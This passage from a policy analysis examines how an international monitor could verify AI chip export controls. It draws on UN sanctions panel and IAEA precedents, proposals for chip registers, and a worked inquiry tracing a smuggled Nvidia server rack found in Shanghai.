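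Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024, and the experts stopped work on 30 April, according to Green, Gowan and Ungar of the International Crisis Group. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it. Their founding text, the UK government's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024), directs the team to "monitor and report" breaches and publish its findings, but mentions no power to demand information.

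Russia and China do not belong to the new team, so they cannot veto its reports. It has published at least two. The second covered North Korea's cyber operations and overseas IT workers, and the same eleven countries issued a joint statement with it. But the team lacks the UN's standing. Before it existed, the former coordinator had warned that nobody would be obliged to help a monitor outside the UN. He also expected such a body to need expensive lawyers, because companies it named would sue. A chip monitor that accused a cloud company of smuggling would need either a large legal budget or immunity written into its founding agreement.

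The IAEA has much stronger rights on paper. The UN Security Council's 2009 resolution only urged states to help the panel, but it required North Korea to give the IAEA whatever access to people, documents, equipment and facilities the agency considered necessary. However, North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors two months earlier and did not let them back. The panel noted in its 2013 report that by 2012 the agency could see construction at the Yongbyon nuclear complex but could not determine what it was for.

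An earlier dispute also shows what inspectors can do once inside. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Laboratory analysis by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that North Korea had done so several times. The agency asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's board referred the matter to the Security Council. Inspectors had detected the false declaration by measuring the material, without an informant or a seized document, but they never established how much plutonium was missing.

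Those two sites were undeclared, and a chip monitor would have the same difficulty with a secret data centre. For such cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections". One member can demand an inspection anywhere on another's territory, and the other has no right to refuse. Governments have been extremely reluctant to demand these inspections, and none did in the convention's first 25 years.

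### Proposals for a register of chips

Under several proposals, states would create records that a monitor would have the right to consult. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners of AI chips and operators of data centres would register each chip and its location with a central regulator, and every sale would require an update. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would instead require makers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer of a chip with a unique identity number. It argues that these companies are sophisticated enough to do this easily.

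That is plausible for Nvidia or Dell, but less so for companies further down the chain. Prosecutors in Florida accuse the owner of a licensed distributor of joining the smugglers, and an owner who did that would misreport sales when it suited him. The register could also be wrong even if companies reported truthfully. In the Super Micro case, it would have had the correct serial numbers for 2,107 servers but listed them at warehouses that held only dummies.

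A register therefore needs somebody to check it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip factories and manufacturers report how much they produce and sell. Inspectors would make regular and surprise audits, and compare the register with factory logs, shipping documents and the purchase records of large users. These checks could reveal missing chips even if one site had forged its labels perfectly, as long as the totals didn't match. For example, if factories had made three million chips and inspectors could find only 2.8 million, working or scrapped, 200,000 would be missing.

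The most intrusive scheme is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would put declared groups of AI chips under continuous on-site verification. If the inspecting body could not be sure that the chips were doing only permitted work, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The draft draws on the IAEA's use of round-the-clock cameras and, to some extent, on its standard of proof, because uncertainty alone would require a shutdown.

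Chips smuggled before the register began are a problem for all these schemes. China would have to either declare them in its opening inventory, which would amount to admitting where they came from, or leave them out and start with a false declaration. An amnesty for earlier imports would probably make honest declarations more likely, though it would reward the buyers.

### A worked inquiry from the Shanghai serial numbers

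If a monitor had existed in November 2026 and had found the Chinese loan documents before Bloomberg did, it would have had the serial numbers of a restricted Nvidia rack and an address in Shanghai.

The documents may have contained leads to other equipment. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the rack for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. NewsBricks is a minor outlet, so its details need confirmation. If the figure is right, the loan was more than three times the likely price of one rack, so the lender presumably took other equipment as security too. The monitor would also want the serial numbers of that equipment.

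It would then write to the parties that might know how the rack got there.

| Whom the monitor asks | What a full answer would add | What the monitor could say after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte, the maker | The first buyer's name, the delivery address and the promise not to divert | Loan documents place a restricted system in Shanghai; its origin is unknown |
| The first buyer, in Malaysia | A resale invoice, or a chance to see the rack still in Malaysia | Gigabyte sold this company the rack, and the company has not accounted for it |
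| Malaysian customs | The import declaration and any export declaration or permit | Gigabyte sent the rack to Malaysia; nobody has shown whether it arrived or who sent it on |

Gigabyte confirmed that the buyer was Malaysian but withheld the name. According to The Straits Times, the company said it would cooperate with the relevant authorities if new evidence emerged, but it might not have counted an international monitor as one of them. If Gigabyte had said nothing, the monitor could have asked Nvidia which server maker bought the chips, or asked Taiwan for the export declaration. However, Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would probably object to its joining an agreement as a state. The drafters would need a special arrangement to give the monitor rights over records in Taiwan, where most of these servers are made.

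The buyer's name would be very useful because the public evidence allows very different explanations. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* pointed out that Bloomberg had not established that Megaspeed diverted the rack. According to NewsBricks, Gigabyte said that its customer was not one of the seven companies the United States had just blacklisted. That would rule out Megaspeed and Speedmatrix as the direct buyer, but not a company acting for them.

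A buyer's refusal to reply would not by itself show that it was guilty, because its lawyers might have told it not to answer anyone while Malaysian police were investigating. The refusal would be much stronger evidence if the company still claimed to have the rack, because letting an inspector see it would take only an afternoon.

Malaysian customs could narrow the possibilities further:

- If there is no import declaration, somebody probably rerouted the rack before it reached Malaysia, or brought it in under a false description.
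- An import declaration with no export record would suggest that somebody smuggled the rack out, unless it is still in the country.
- An export declaration would name the next company to ask, even if it described the rack as something else.
- A permit to send the rack to China would mean that the Malaysian government had known.

Customs officials might need the seller's help to find the right file. The Rakyat Post reported that Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia for its customer records, which suggests that his ministry did not already have a usable list of buyers.

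If all of them refused, and China also declined to let anyone into the data centre, the monitor would have one set of documents placing a restricted system in Shanghai and no second source to confirm it. Under the UN panel's standard, that would justify an open investigation and perhaps a paragraph in the annual report, but not a finding against a named company or state. Under the IAEA's standard, it could support a finding against any member bound to account for the rack. China would have failed to show that a chip listed on its territory was either declared or absent. Malaysia's position would depend on whether anybody could show that the rack had gone there, which is why Gigabyte's answer matters more than the others.

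### How late the evidence arrives

A monitor that relied on court papers and press reports would have learned of most shipments about a year or more after they happened. The table counts each delay from a particular order or shipment because the start of a conspiracy is often unclear.

| Case | Order or shipment | First public charge or report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lui, California | Order for 27 servers, January 2024 | Arrest, October 2026 | About 33 months |
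| Hsu, Houston | First chips inspected and shipped, November 2024 | Plea announced, December 2025 | About 13 months |
| Rack in Shanghai | Shipment to Malaysia, late 2025 | Bloomberg report, November 2026 | About a year |
| Super Micro, New York | Diversions up to mid-May 2025 | Indictment unsealed, March 2026 | About 10 months |
| Flying Tiger, Taiwan | First servers sent to China, January 2026 | Raids, May 2026 | About 4 months |

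The authorities usually knew earlier than the public. Agents stopped Hsu's chips in Atlanta three months after his first shipment, but prosecutors did not announce the case for more than nine months after that. If the United States had been required to report seizures promptly to a monitor, as UN members were under the North Korea sanctions, the monitor could have known about the case in the spring of 2025. The Justice Department would have resisted, since a leak could have warned Gong and Yuan's network before the undercover operation began. A workable rule might let a state delay its report during an investigation, but states could abuse that exception.

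These delays also come only from schemes that somebody discovered. Including the shipments that nobody has yet found would make the typical delay longer.

How much a year's delay matters depends on the agreement. If states had agreed to limit the number of chips each could hold, a late discovery would still be useful, because servers last for years and the monitor could correct its count. If they had agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size, a year would often be too long. A large training run usually takes a few months, so the smuggled chips could have completed one before they were discovered.

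### Whether shared rules would bring more cooperation

These cases may be a poor guide to what a future monitor could obtain, because the governments involved were dealing with one country's rules. Singapore and Malaysia have both said they don't enforce unilateral export controls. If they signed an international agreement, their customs services would be enforcing their own rule, and the agreement could oblige officials to share files that they now have no legal basis for sharing.

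Malaysia's catch-all permit and Singapore's use of fraud law both look like attempts to fit another country's policy into local statutes. A shared rule would make this unnecessary, and it should help most with obtaining customs and company records in transit countries. Members might also benefit from cooperating, because the draft superintelligence agreement would let a country keep using its AI chips as long as inspectors could verify that the use was safe.

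An international monitor may get little cooperation even when the rules are shared. The UN sanctions on North Korea bound every member state, and Russia and China had voted for them. But according to 38 North, half the panel's letters went unanswered, and the sanctions committee acted on none of its enforcement recommendations after 2017. Cooperation between friendly governments can fail too. Singapore asked the United States for help investigating evasion of US rules, and its government says it received little.

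Malaysia changed its tone in November 2026 only after the new American licensing rule, which suggests that access to chips can matter more to a government than principle. Nvidia also reportedly told manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbours. A monitor could not impose such restrictions itself, but its members could agree to withhold chips from a country that refused to share its files.

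Companies might act faster than governments. The former coordinator wrote that banks and insurers eagerly used the details in the panel's reports to cut off sanctions evaders, even when the UN did nothing. Server makers could use a chip monitor's reports in the same way. A smuggler refused by one seller would then find it harder to order from another under a different name.

### A state that hides its own purchases

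The defendants in these cases were mostly private traders, and some were careless, discussing China in group chats and taking payment by bank transfer. The unidentified owners of the Shanghai rack let a lender write down its serial number. A government buying chips in secret could avoid leaving much of this evidence. It would not need a loan, and it could tell its own customs officers not to open the crates. It could also put the servers in a guarded military building and stop publishing the tenders and loan records that reporters have used.

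But states do leave evidence, because moving heavy goods takes many people who need instructions. In July 2013 Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean ship carrying Cuban fighter jets and missile parts. Its papers declared only sugar, but according to the annexes to the panel's 2014 report, the captain had a loading sheet that identified trailers belonging to missile systems. Phone numbers and log entries on board pointed to North Korean embassy staff in Cuba, according to *North Korean embassies facilitate illegal arms procurement*.

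The panel also had some success when it started with a recovered object. It reported that wreckage from the long-range rocket North Korea launched in December 2012 contained parts of British origin, according to King's College London's *UN sanctions panel North Korea report* (2014). This was much like tracing a server rack from its serial number, except that North Korea had not intended anyone to obtain the wreckage.

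In both examples the panel depended on a government that had powers the panel lacked. Panama could board and search the ship, and South Korea's navy had recovered the wreckage from the sea. Chips are also less likely to be found by accident, because a server can stay in one building until it is obsolete, while a rocket has to fly over some country's waters. Satellite images might show a new data centre's power lines and cooling equipment, but not whose chips are inside.

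The seller's records would be harder for a state to hide. A government that wants Nvidia chips has to get them from a company abroad, and that company and its suppliers know how many they made and whom they invoiced. A secret purchase would leave fewer messages and bank transfers than Hsu did, but inspectors would still find fewer chips than had been produced. This check works only for imported chips. China also makes AI chips at home, and if the government controlled both the factory and the data centre, the monitor would have no outside seller to ask and would need inspectors inside the factory.
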